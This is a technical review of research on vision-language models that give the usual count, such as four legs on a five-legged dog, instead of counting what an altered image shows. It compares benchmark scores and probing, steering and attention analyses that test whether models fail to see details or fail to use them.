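A model can score perfectly on the original images just by recalling the usual number, so priors can't explain the whole drop from 100% to 17.05%. Some of it may come from poor counting.

The bias rate partly addresses this objection. In the six domains other than illusions, about nine out of ten wrong answers were the usual number. Most of these answers probably came from the prior, but the models may have miscounted even without it.

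The remaining answers suggest that the models would often have miscounted even if they hadn't relied on the prior answer. In those six domains, 11.4% of responses were correct and 8.4% were errors other than the prior answer, so when the models didn't give the prior answer, they were right only about 57% of the time. After the researchers removed the background, the proportion was similar, at 59% over all seven domains. Models probably depart from the prior more often on easier pictures, so even these figures may overstate how well they count. In a separate probing experiment, Vo and colleagues found that a small open-weight model could tell four plain rectangles from five only 65.52% of the time.

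#### Long counts

Some items would be difficult even without a misleading prior, such as counting 14 stripes on an altered US flag, 31 pieces on a chessboard, or 20 lines on a Go board. Errors on these items could be ordinary miscounts.

Miscounts should produce a range of wrong numbers, though, and the models mostly gave the usual number. On flags, they did so in 88.92% of responses, and only 1.83% were other errors. Always missing one element could explain the usual number on at most half of the flags, far short of 88.92%, because the other half have one element fewer than usual. A model that always missed one stripe would say "13" for a US flag with 14 stripes, but "11" for one with 12. The same reasoning applies to game boards, where the researchers both added and removed rows and columns.

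These failures also occur with small counts. Altered chessboards have only seven or nine rows or columns, yet the models averaged 3.75% accuracy on them. Vo and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly counted the rows and columns of plain grids 74.26% of the time. Its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 1.79% on the altered game boards. The comparison is rough because the models and grids differ, but the gap is large.

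These checks don't rule out a mixture of poor counting and recall. A model might fail to count the lines on a Go board and answer "19" from memory. That explanation is less convincing for a dog with five clearly visible legs.

The animals have a different weakness. Every altered animal has exactly one extra leg, so overlooking a leg always produces the prior answer.

The Maserati car logo avoids this problem. It normally has three prongs, and the altered version has five, so a model that missed one prong would answer "four" rather than the prior answer, "three". Wrong answers other than the prior one make up only 0.88% of responses to all logos, and accuracy on car logos is 0.44%. Maserati pictures are about a fifth of the logo images, so at least 94% of the responses to them must have been "three". Missing a single prong can't explain that, but failing to make out the logo at all could.

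#### Small logos

Accuracy was 0.44% on car logos and 17.57% on shoe logos. Vo and colleagues suggest that it was lower on car logos because they take up little of the picture. If a model can't detect how many points a logo's star has, the usual number is a sensible guess. The bias rate would then be high without the model disregarding anything it could detect.

To check whether small details explain the failures, the researchers compared accuracy at three image sizes. Mean accuracy over all domains rose from 15.43% when the longer side of the image was 384 pixels to 18.28% when it was 1,152 pixels. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed, while o4-mini's rose by 5.91 points. The researchers conclude that lack of detail is not the main problem.

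This conclusion is reasonable for the benchmark as a whole, but it may not hold for car logos. Enlarging the whole picture leaves the logo just as small relative to the rest of it. The average over seven domains could also hide a bigger improvement on logos. o4-mini scored 13.24% on logos at the largest size, compared with 9.31% over all three sizes, so size made some difference. On animals, it scored zero at the largest size. The animals are therefore better evidence than the car logos that models give the usual number even when the altered detail is clear.

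In early tests, some models, including o4-mini, correctly counted the four stripes of an altered Adidas logo on a white background. Vo and colleagues then put the logos on shoes worn by athletes to make the task harder. The early result supports their claim that context matters, although a logo on a shoe is probably also smaller and harder to see. The 17.57% for shoe logos therefore comes from a setting chosen to be difficult and doesn't measure how often models misread altered logos in general.

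#### Generated pictures

Image generators can leave flaws that confuse a model, such as a leg that blends into the body. But people who were tested on the animal images could read them, which is evidence that such flaws didn't cause the models' errors on those images.

Flaws in generated images may have caused some errors on animals and logos, the only two domains that used image generators, but they can't explain why the models also gave the usual number for images drawn with code. Code produced the images in the other five domains. A flag drawn with code has sharp edges and an exact number of stripes, yet accuracy was 9.25% on flags and 2.26% on game boards.

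## Do newer, larger and reasoning models do better?

Some newer models do far better on VLMBias than the five that Vo and colleagues originally tested, but others do only slightly better. ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives scores of 77.4% for its own Seed2.0 Pro and 21.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, compared with an average of 17.05% for the original five. Larger models usually give the prior answer less often than smaller ones from the same family. Thinking mode and image tools have had small average effects in studies that gave the same models the same questions with and without them.

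### Recent scores on VLMBias

The scores below come from the Seed2.0 card and ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026), which both list the test as "VLMsAreBiased". "High" means the model ran at a high reasoning setting.

| Model | VLMBias score | Where ByteDance got the score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4% | Own test |
| GPT-5.1 High | 21.7% | Another report |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | Another report |
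| Seed1.5-VL | 26.5% | Own test |
| GPT-5.2 High | 28.0% | Own test |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.2% | Own test |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6% | Another report |
| Seed2.0 Mini | 58.4% | Own test |
| Seed1.8 | 62.0% | Own test |
| Seed2.0 Lite | 74.8% | Own test |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4% | Own test |

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and ByteDance have all released newer models than these. The results table in ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1* has no VLMBias score.

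These scores may not be comparable with the original 17.05%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.02% in the tests by Vo and colleagues but 24.3% here. Google may have updated the model in between, or the testers may have used different questions or averaged the results differently.

The method of averaging can change a score by several points. Vo and colleagues averaged over the seven domains, so the 84 pictures of game boards count as much as the 396 optical illusions. Giving each image equal weight would raise the original five-model average from 17.05% to 22.2%, because the illusions, where guessing earns 50%, would then carry 28% of the weight. If ByteDance's figures are averages over images, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were no more accurate than the original five models from early 2025 were on average.

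The scores for the best Seed models are too high to explain this way. Even if Seed2.0 Pro answered every question about illusions correctly, to reach 77.4% on the whole benchmark it would need to be right on 68% of the other images if the score is an average over images, or 74% if it is an average over domains. The original five models were right on about 11% of those images by either method.

Seed1.8 scored 62.0% on VLMBias at its highest thinking setting. The model can also use a tool that crops an image to inspect one area, but it appears not to have done so here, because the model card marks results obtained with that tool and this one is unmarked.

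ByteDance also ran several of the tests on its competitors' models, and it had little reason to look for the settings that suited them best. That might account for a few points, but probably not for the gap of almost 50 points between GPT-5.2 and Seed2.0 Pro.

### Could the test have entered training?

VLMBias has been public since 2025, so its images and answers could be in the training data of later models. The notebook *Testing Gemini 3 Pro* (Batra, 2025) downloads the images, questions and correct answers from Hugging Face with a single line of code. A developer collecting data from the web could include such a dataset by accident.

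A developer could also make similar pictures and train a model on them. That wouldn't be leakage, but it could raise the score without making the model better at counting. Every altered animal in VLMBias has exactly one extra leg. A model that learned to recognise edited animals and add one to the usual number would get all of them right but fail on a dog with three or six legs.

One way to look for leakage is to check whether a model improved much more on VLMBias than on other tests. From Seed1.5-VL to Seed1.8, the score rose by 35.5 points on VLMBias but only 3.6 points on HallusionBench, which also includes altered images. Taken alone, this difference suggests possible leakage.

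But Seed1.5-VL had far more room to improve on VLMBias, so the percentage reduction in errors is a fairer comparison. Seed1.8 made 48% fewer errors than Seed1.5-VL on VLMBias, 55% fewer on CountBench (counting objects in ordinary pictures), 54% fewer on MMVP (noticing visual details) and only 9% fewer on HallusionBench. The improvement on VLMBias therefore fits a general improvement in counting and noticing details, although leakage remains possible.

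New pictures are a better check. Batra drew nine test images with code, four of them in the style of VLMBias, including a cat with six legs and a US flag with seven stripes. Gemini 3 Pro answered all nine correctly. This is weak evidence, since a model that gets only half of such pictures right would still get all four right one time in 16. The drawings were also very simple, and the cat drawing had "Count carefully!" written on it.

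### CounterCount

CounterCount (Alzahrani and colleagues, revised autumn 2026) provides a much larger set of new pictures. The team had Google's image generator Nano-Banana draw a typical subject, then edit the picture to change the number of one part. A person checked every pair, and the team regenerated any that failed. The set has 554 pairs covering 379 subjects and 228 kinds of part, and its pictures include a cottage with three chimneys and a giraffe with five heads. The changes vary in size and include removals, so a model couldn't reliably get the right count by adding one to the usual number.

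The main test was multiple choice, and average accuracy fell from 91.6% on original images to 49.5% on counterfactual ones. Each question offered the correct number, the usual number and two others close to them. When the models had to complete a sentence instead, their averages were 90.9% and 46.8%, so the list of options explains little of the drop.

When the models answered incorrectly on counterfactual images, they chose the usual number 77% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have chosen it 33% of the time.

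The two most accurate models on the counterfactual images were Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), both open-weight. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored 47.5%. All three are from 2026, so recent models still have the problem. However, Alzahrani and colleagues switched thinking mode off for all 16 models in this test, and the average includes several small models with around 4 billion parameters. The 16 don't include any Seed models, so CounterCount can't confirm ByteDance's scores.

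The higher score on CounterCount (49.5%, compared with 17.05% on VLMBias) isn't evidence of progress, because the two benchmarks' pictures differ so much. On flags, models averaged 78% on CounterCount and 9.25% on VLMBias. A typical altered flag in CounterCount is a Japanese flag with two red circles, while VLMBias adds or removes a single star or stripe on flags that may have dozens.

Accuracy varied widely across CounterCount's 17 categories. It was 82% for houses and other buildings, 29% for mythical creatures and 20% for insects, spiders and similar animals. In the last group, models gave the usual number 73% of the time. These animals have many thin legs, so models may have made some of these errors because they failed to count the legs.

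#### Missing parts

Models gave the prior answer much more often when the edit removed something than when it added something. The bias rate was 64 to 67% when a part was removed, as in a cat with three legs, and 22 to 36% when one was added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that models overlook a missing part more easily than an extra one, and then fill the gap from prior knowledge.

A model might also assume that a cat's fourth leg is hidden behind the others, which would be a sensible guess for most photographs. The wording of the question may also mislead it. One picture shows the cartoon character Pikachu without its red cheeks, and the question "How many red cheeks does this pikachu have?" implies that there are some.

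People were rarely misled by such pictures, but a qualifying trial had prepared them. It used ten images, six of them counterfactual, including a three-legged cat and the Pikachu without cheeks, and people had to answer at least seven of eight questions correctly to enter the main study. They therefore knew that parts could be missing and had already shown that they could count them. The models answered each question without this preparation, so people's 97.5% on the counterfactual images somewhat overstates how well they would do on equal terms. Still, the preparation can hardly account for their 48-point lead over the models.

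### PriVE-Bench

PriVE-Bench, the benchmark from *Seeing What Is Actually There*, covers counting, missing parts, logos, everyday objects and brain scans. The table gives each model's average over these five domains. The last two columns show the change, in points, in accuracy on the counterfactual images when the model also saw the original, or when it saw the more helpful of two close-up views.

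| Model | Originals | Counterfactuals | Prior answer | Both images shown | Better close-up view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | +7.8 | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | +0.7 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3% | 31.6% | 66.2% | +10.1 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% | +9.5 | −2.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8% | 27.5% | 68.6% | +4.4 | +0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1% | 37.5% | 59.7% | +4.0 | −5.7 |
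| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9% | 39.7% | 53.9% | −8.0 | −5.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | 61.1% | +11.4 | −0.7 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most accurate on the counterfactual images, though neither was the best on the originals. All eight models were less accurate on the counterfactual images than on the originals, and they gave the answer that prior knowledge suggested to more than half of the questions about them. The rate was highest for counting (77.9%) and for logos and patterns on clothing (68.4%).

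These scores probably understate how well the models would do in ordinary use, because the prompts included a reminder of what is usually true. Some models also had trouble with the original images, so priors can't explain all their errors.

### Does a larger model do better?

Larger models usually do better on recent tests. In most of the open-weight families tested in CounterCount, larger models were more accurate on counterfactual images and had a lower bias rate. Gemma-3 was the exception, with lower accuracy and a higher bias rate in its larger versions. Vo and colleagues also found more bias in the larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL.

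PriVE-Bench shows the same split. The larger Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models were 8.7 and 10.0 points more accurate on counterfactual images than the smaller ones, but the larger Gemma-3 was 9.2 points less accurate. The larger Gemma-3 has now done worse on two independent benchmarks with different pictures and prompts, so a quirk of either test is unlikely to be the cause. On the original images, it was 7.3 points more accurate than the smaller one.

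A larger model can also have a higher bias rate even if it counts better. For example, if a small model counts correctly on 20% of counterfactual images and half of its errors are the usual number, its bias rate is 40%. If a larger model counts correctly on 30% but has learned more about what is typical, so that 80% of its errors are the usual number, its bias rate is 56%. This could reconcile some of the conflicting results about size, but not those for Gemma-3, where accuracy fell too.

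ByteDance's Seed2.0 models also improve with size, from 58.4% for Mini to 74.8% for Lite and 77.4% for Pro. But size seems to matter less than how a developer trains the model. Seed2.0 Mini scored twice as high as GPT-5.2, although it is very unlikely to be the larger model. Price is only a rough guide to size, but ByteDance charges about a sixtieth of GPT-5.2's price per input token for Mini.

Contrastive models such as CLIP show a similar pattern with a different kind of shortcut. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 of these models using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between model size and performance was 0.68 on ImageNet. It fell to 0.48 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which one attribute can mislead a model,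 and to 0.05 on UrbanCars, where several attributes can.

The amount and quality of training data were more consistently related to accuracy on the groups of images that models found hardest. At a similar scale, carefully selected training data improved results by up to 25%. Better data may not fix the errors in VLMBias, though, because those involve known facts, such as the number of legs on a dog, and these tests concern misleading associations between features. The tests also show that a larger model can do better on standard images without being more robust.

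### Does it help to be good at counting?

A model can count ordinary objects well and still fail on VLMBias. The Seed1.8 model card includes CountBench and Point-Bench, a test of whether a model can point to the right place in an image.

| Model | CountBench | Point-Bench | VLMBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.0% | 33.8% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.1 High | 91.0% | 41.8% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0% | 62.7% | 24.3% |
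| Seed1.5-VL | 91.8% | 74.9% | 26.5% |
| Seed1.8 | 96.3% | 76.5% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3% | 85.5% | 50.6% |

The first four models all scored about 91% on CountBench but no more than about 30% on VLMBias. Pointing accurately at objects is evidently not enough to do well on VLMBias, since Seed1.5-VL pointed much more accurately than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but scored slightly lower.

Gemini 3 Pro and Seed1.8, the two models that did best on VLMBias, also had the smallest counting errors on FSC-147, a test with large numbers of similar objects in each picture. Their counts were off by 12 to 14 objects on average, compared with 18 to 28 for the other four models. Better counting may therefore help on VLMBias, but these two models are also newer than most of the others and better at many tasks, so comparing six models isn't enough to separate the effect of counting from that of general ability.

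The benefit of training a model to count probably depends on the training pictures. If they show dogs with four legs and cars with four wheels, the model can nearly always answer correctly by recalling the usual number, so training rewards recall as much as counting. Pictures of three or seven apples are more useful because there is no usual number to recall. Even then, a model might learn to count apples but still recall the number of legs on a dog instead of counting them.

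### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning helps a little on average, but not enough to produce a high score. Three of the five models in the original VLMBias test, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were built to reason before answering. o3 and o4-mini were the most accurate of the five, but only by about two to six points, and Gemini came fourth. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored below 30% with reasoning set to high.

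In the cleanest comparison, CounterCount (Alzahrani and colleagues) tested four models on the same questions with thinking mode on and off. The models were a small and a large one from each of the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families, and each could write up to 16,384 tokens. With thinking on, accuracy on counterfactual images rose by an average of 3.8 points on multiple-choice questions and 4.6 points on sentence completion. The bias rate fell by 3.2 and 4.1 points, respectively.

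The gain from thinking mode is small compared with the 42.1-point gap between original and counterfactual images in the main test. It is also uncertain because the team ran thinking mode only once. With 554 images, the standard error for one model's accuracy is about 2.1 points, so a change of 3.8 points in a single model could be due to chance, though an average over four models is more reliable.

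The two runs differed in how the models chose each token as well as in thinking mode. The models always took the most probable next token when thinking was off, but picked at random from the likely ones when it was on. Repeating the thinking run several times would show how much of the gain comes from reasoning.

#### Can a model reason for too long?

Vo and colleagues found that accuracy on the counting questions rose to about 40% as models spent more tokens on reasoning, then fell. They attribute the fall to "overthinking".

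That explanation may be right, but accuracy could also fall because some pictures are harder than others. If the model sets its own reasoning length, it will probably write more about harder pictures. Longer answers would then be less accurate on average even if every extra token helped. The peak of 40% may likewise come from pictures of medium difficulty rather than from an ideal length of reasoning.

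A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving a model the same pictures several times with different limits on the length of its reasoning. If accuracy on each picture first rose and then fell as the limit increased, the length itself would be responsible. ByteDance's cards report Seed1.8's VLMBias score only at the highest of its four thinking settings, so they don't show which explanation is right for that benchmark.

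### Do tools help?

Many recent models can crop or enlarge part of an image before they answer. These tools can help only if the model uses them, and Vo and colleagues found that o4-mini rarely did so on VLMBias. A model is unlikely to zoom in on a dog's legs if it is already confident that the dog has four.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* avoids this problem by supplying the close-up views itself. The researchers prepared a crop and an enlarged panel for each picture, both centred on the altered detail, and for some pictures a box or an outline around it. The model therefore didn't have to locate the detail. They kept the question the same and added no labels that would give away the answer.

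Averaged over all eight models, the close-up views still barely changed accuracy, which fell by 0.9 points with the crop and 0.2 points with the enlarged panel. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 improved with both views, and Claude gained 11.8 points from the enlarged panel. Of the six open-weight models, only InternVL3.5-8B improved with either view, by at most half a point.

In some cases, the models replaced the prior answer with an unclear one. When InternVL3.5-38B was given the crop, its bias rate fell by 2.8 points, but its accuracy fell by 5.7 points and its share of other answers rose by 8.5 points.

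The effect also depended on the type of picture. Crops raised accuracy by 4.4 points for everyday objects with unusual features, where the model has to detect one detail, such as a changed colour. For counting, the enlarged panel did better than the crop or the box but still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Counting requires a model to find every part and keep track of which ones it has included, and a larger view of one area does little to help.

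Cropping works well when a model's main difficulty is finding something small. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which asks models to locate buttons and other items in screenshots, Seed1.8's score rose from 64.3% to 73.1% with its cropping tool. The weak results on PriVE-Bench suggest that small details aren't the main difficulty there, at least for the open-weight models.

Showing the original and counterfactual images together helped more than the close-ups did. Accuracy rose for seven of the eight models, by as much as 11.4 points for Gemma-3-27B, but fell by 8.0 points for Gemma-3-12B. The pair makes the change easier to notice, but someone with an unusual image won't normally have a matching ordinary one to compare it with.

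These tests don't cover everything a model with tools could do. The researchers chose the views in advance, whereas a model on its own could look at each leg in turn, mark the ones it has counted and check the total. To do this, it would have to allow for an unusual number of legs before it had any evidence of one.

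## Does the model fail to see, or fail to use what it sees?

VLMs fail in both ways, sometimes in the same answer. In the few open-weight models that researchers have examined internally, information about an altered detail often reaches the language model, which may still give the usual answer. But VLMs also miscount plain shapes that have no usual number, so prior knowledge can't explain every error.

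### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model answers that a five-legged dog has four legs. The vision encoder may have produced nearly the same features for this dog as for an ordinary one, in which case no later part of the model can recover the difference. Or the features may differ clearly, but the language model still answers "four" because dogs normally have four legs.

A model can give the same wrong answer whether it fails to see the fifth leg or sees it but doesn't use the information, so researchers need other evidence. If the model can't see the leg, a classifier trained on its features should be unable to separate five-legged dogs from four-legged ones, and the model will probably also have trouble counting five plain bars. If the model sees the leg but doesn't use the information, the classifier should separate the dogs and the model should count the bars easily. Changing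 how the model weighs the information it has should then correct some of its answers.

Some failures could count as either a problem of seeing or a problem of using what is seen. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), a study of classic optical illusions, found that many models gave the same answer after the picture had changed. Of the five possible causes it lists, low image resolution is a problem of seeing, and a language model's tendency to continue with the most likely words is a problem of use. A weak connection between the vision and language parts could be either.

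### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal features to test what information they hold. The model itself stays unchanged. To probe for a fifth leg, researchers run many pictures through the model and record a list of features x for each one at a chosen layer. The probe then computes

P(five legs) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))),

where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. It learns w and b from labelled pictures, and researchers test it on new ones.

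The probe only computes a weighted sum of the features, so it can't do much visual analysis of its own. If it classifies 95% of new pictures correctly when guessing would get 50%, the features must contain something that correlates with the number of legs and is easy to extract.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses this information. The probe's weights come from thousands of labelled examples, and the model's later layers may respond to different combinations of features. For instance, while the model is counting legs in a photograph, a probe might detect whether the scene is indoors, even if the count doesn't depend on that. To show that the model uses a piece of information, researchers have to alter it inside the model and check whether the answer changes. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be there in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

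### Probing for the fifth leg

Vo and colleagues probed one small open-weight model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, which combines a 400-million-parameter vision encoder with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. They made 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, using the same image generator as for VLMBias, and kept 696 for the final test. They trained separate probes on the outputs of the encoder and of the projection that links it to the language model, and on the language model's last layer.

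They repeated the test on pictures cropped to the lower half, where the legs are, and on drawings of four or five plain rectangles. The rectangles are a control because a drawing has no usual number of them. Guessing would score 50% in every column.

| Source of the answer | Animals, full picture | Animals, lower half | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 95.26% | 95.98% | 99.42% |
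| Probe after the projection | 91.24% | 93.39% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the last language layer | 89.08% | 95.40% | 100.00% |
| The model's own answer | 49.71% | 41.95% | 65.52% |

The model scored 49.71% by answering "four" almost every time, which is right for about half the animals, rather than by guessing at random. It gave that answer for 99.43% of the five-legged animals and must have given it for nearly all the others too.

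Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it. The first claim is plausible, but the probe may have had an easier cue. In VLMBias, the image generator makes a five-legged animal by editing a picture of a normal one. If only the five-legged animals were edited, a probe could detect traces of editing instead of the leg. The rectangles avoid this problem, although a fifth rectangle may add ink that a probe could detect without counting.

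The second part has less support. Probe accuracy on the full pictures fell by 4.0 points across the projection and by only 2.2 points across the whole language model. With 696 test pictures, the second drop could easily be chance. So the language model kept the information about the legs but didn't use it to answer correctly.

The results on rectangles make it harder to attribute this gap to the prior. The probe on the last layer separated four rectangles from five perfectly, but the model answered correctly only 65.52% of the time. That gap is 34.5 points, compared with 39.4 for the animals, even though the model has no prior about the number of rectangles. This model seems to be poor at stating a number even when its features distinguish the pictures. The prior better explains why its wrong answers on animals were almost always "four".

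The results from cropping the animals support the same conclusion. The model said "four" for fewer of the five-legged animals (78.30%), but its overall accuracy fell too. If the test had equal numbers of four- and five-legged animals, an accuracy of 41.95% means the model was wrong about at least 16% of the four-legged ones. The model gave the prior answer less often, but mostly made other mistakes instead.

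The probes also had an advantage over the model because each probe averaged features over many tokens, while a language model produces its answer from the last token in the sequence. Information about the fifth leg may be present in the visual tokens but never reach the last token.

All these results come from a single vision-language model whose language model is very small. A larger language model might use the image features better, or it might have stronger priors. Outsiders can't run the same test on GPT-5 or Claude because their developers don't release the internal features. However, *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites other research suggesting that failures with basic shapes and simple visual arithmetic can start in the language model even when the image features are adequate.

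### Following the answer through the layers

*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method, which shows which answer a model favours partway through its computation. The study applied it to pictures with the wrong colour or size, such as a blue strawberry or a fly larger than a strawberry. It tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each (LLaVA-Next, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro) on 575 colour pairs and 877 size pairs.

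Early decoding treats the internal state h at layer l as if it were the final one. It applies the model's last normalisation step, σ, and then the matrix W, which converts a state into a score for each word, so the scores at that layer are W·σ(h). Researchers can then compare the scores for "red" and "blue" at every layer.

When the question was "What color is this strawberry?", the colour in the picture became the models' leading answer by the middle layers and rarely switched afterwards. When the question was "What color are most strawberries?", the usual colour gained probability in the middle and late layers, but the colour in the picture often overtook it near the end. In LLaVA-Next, the leading answer switched between the two at least once in 57% of the size examples and 58% of the colour examples. In the other two models, it switched in 11 to 34% of examples.

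The models' final answers usually followed the picture rather than general knowledge. On questions about "this" object, accuracy was 82 to 94% on the counterfactual images, an average of only 4.0 points lower than on the originals. The models also followed the picture on questions about "most" objects, which call for general knowledge. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on those questions about size fell from 96.64% with an ordinary picture to 23.15% with a counterfactual one.

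The opposite happens with legs, so VLMs evidently don't always favour priors over pictures. Colour may be easier because it covers most of the object, so a model can read it from almost any part of the picture. To count legs, a model has to find each one and distinguish it from the others.

Golovanevsky and colleagues also altered the models' internal states. For each counterfactual image, they recorded the state of the last text token under the "this" question and under the "most" question, then averaged the difference over all images to get a steering vector. Adding this vector at several layers shifts the model's answers towards the picture, and subtracting it shifts them towards the prior. Steering towards the picture changed 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the prior answer to the counterfactual one.

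Because the image stayed the same, the information needed for the new answers must already have been in the model. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the answers themselves changed. But the evidence covers colour and size. A similar vector might do little to correct leg counts if the model has never counted the legs.

### Does the model attend to the right place?

In each layer of a language model, a token receives information from earlier tokens. The attention weight on token j is exp(z_j) divided by the sum of exp(z_k) over all available tokens k, where z_k is the score the model computes for token k. The weights add up to one, so they show how the model divides its attention between the words and the parts of the picture.

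Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, tracked these weights across the layers of several VLMs. In every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average visual token received less attention than the average text token, but the visual share grew with depth. Attention to the image was low in layers 6 to 11, and in layers 16 to 26 it was concentrated on small regions that tended to contain the answer.

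To check this on more than a few examples, Liu and colleagues used a dataset in which people had marked the region that supports each answer. The deeper layers attended more to the marked regions than to the rest of the picture, even when the model's answer was wrong. In one such case, the model attended to the relevant part of a picture of a Logitech product but wrongly named a "nano receiver". Liu and colleagues suggest that "Logitech" and "nano receiver" often occur together in the training text.

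They then used the models' own attention to highlight the image. They picked the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the human markings on a small set of examples, turned that attention into a smooth mask, laid it over the image and asked the question again. This improved accuracy in the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without further training. The models had apparently located useful evidence that they didn't fully use the first time.

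Those were ordinary questions with no deliberate conflict between picture and prior. Vo and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention on counterfactual images. For an Audi logo with five circles, the model answered "4" even though its last layer attended strongly to all five. They found similar cases among flags, patterned grids and three-legged animals, but these are selected examples, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

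Attention to the right place also doesn't show that a model has detected the right number of objects. A model has to attend to the circles to recognise an Audi logo, but it could identify the brand from them without registering how many there are.

Alzahrani and colleagues marked the counted parts in each of CounterCount's counterfactual images and measured the average attention per visual token in those parts. In Gemma-3-4B, these tokens received 19.6% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong, and in Qwen3-VL-8B they received 35.2% more.

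This is compatible with the result from Liu and colleagues, because a model can attend more to the relevant region than to the background whether its answer is right or wrong, and still attend to that region less when it is wrong. But the comparison doesn't establish whether lower attention causes the errors, since clear, well-separated legs may both attract more attention and be easier to count.

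#### Turning up the attention

Alzahrani and colleagues therefore increased the attention on the marked parts and checked whether the answers improved. They added log α to the marked tokens' scores, which multiplies each token's weight by α before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. If the legs receive 5% of the attention and α is 3, their share rises to 0.15/1.10, or 13.6%. The researchers did this only in the 5 to 10% of attention heads (separate sets of weights within a layer) whose attention best matched the marked regions. In some runs, they also blocked those heads' attention to the rest of the picture.

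Across 14 open-weight models, accuracy on the counterfactual images rose by an average of 3.3 points on multiple-choice questions and 2.7 points on sentence completion. On the multiple-choice questions, the bias rate fell by 4.0 points. Every model improved, although none received new visual information.

The 3.3-point gain is an upper estimate for this method, because Alzahrani and colleagues tried 12 settings per model and reported the best one. Picking the best would produce some apparent gain even if the settings only changed answers at random. The method also needs people to mark the counted parts in advance.

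Gemma-4-31B, the most accurate model on CounterCount's altered images, gained only 0.9 points, while Qwen3-VL-8B gained 5.8. The average gain is less than a tenth of the 42.1-point gap between original and counterfactual images. Too little attention therefore causes only a small part of the errors, at least judging by this fairly mild change to a few heads. Perhaps the models fail later, when they have to turn several attended regions into a number.

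### What happens when the subject is harder to recognise?

If recognising the subject triggers the prior, hiding the subject should help. Alzahrani and colleagues kept the counted parts sharp and blurred everything else, including the rest of the animal or object. The model could still count a parrot's legs but would find it harder to tell they belonged to a parrot.

Average accuracy on the counterfactual images rose by 4.3 points across the 16 models, and the bias rate fell by 4.8 points, so almost all the prior answers that disappeared became correct ones. When Vo and colleagues removed the background and cropped the animals in VLMBias, accuracy rose much more, but about half of the prior answers became other mistakes.

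Blurring hides the subject, but it also makes the counted parts the only sharp thing in the picture, which shows the model where to look. This second effect could raise accuracy without any change in the prior. Blurring around objects with no usual number, such as a group of plain bars, would help measure it. If accuracy rose by four points there too, hiding the subject would explain little of the gain.

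The small gain doesn't rule out a large role for recognition either, because the unblurred parts often reveal the subject. A scaly leg with claws suggests a bird even when the body is blurred. In a trial on Qwen3-VL-8B, stronger blurring slightly reduced the bias rate but didn't improve accuracy.

### Does the prior come from the words or the picture?

Naming the subject in the question could trigger the model's prior knowledge just as well as the picture could. But removing the names from CounterCount's questions made almost no difference, so Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that this knowledge must come from the visual side.

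The test shows only that the models don't need the name to produce the prior answer, because they can recognise a parrot from its picture. It doesn't show where they learned that parrots have two legs, since a model could recognise the bird visually and then recall a fact it read in text.

In VLMBias, adding names to the questions did lower accuracy, most of all for o4-mini on chess pieces. Its accuracy there fell by 28.5 points while its share of prior answers rose by 30.2 points, from 54.17% to 84.38%, so nearly every correct answer it lost was replaced by the usual number. On flags, the average accuracy of the two models that Vo and colleagues tested fell by 6.67 points, and their average share of prior answers rose by the same amount.

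The two experiments may differ in how much the name adds. A parrot is easy to recognise in a photograph, so its name adds little. When asked a neutral question about a drawn board, o4-mini may have counted the pieces without drawing much on what it had learned about the standard set, and the word "chess" may have prompted it to recall the usual number. The drop in accuracy when Vo and colleagues wrote the name into the image also suggests that words can strengthen a prior.

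So both words and pictures can trigger the prior. Finding out where a model learned it would require a different test, using facts that are common in text but rarely visible in images. If models gave the prior answer for those facts as often as they do for the number of legs on a dog, they probably learned it from text.

### Miscounting when there is no prior

VLMs also make counting errors on ordinary pictures. Vo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which VLMs counted objects correctly only 20 to 48% of the time on two collections of everyday images. On BlindTest, a set of simple visual tasks, models averaged 58.07% accuracy, and they counted better when the shapes were further apart. These evaluations date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models are probably better. But Alzahrani and colleagues cite research from 2025 and 2026 that still finds errors at small counts, including *Counting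 to four is still a chore for VLMs*.

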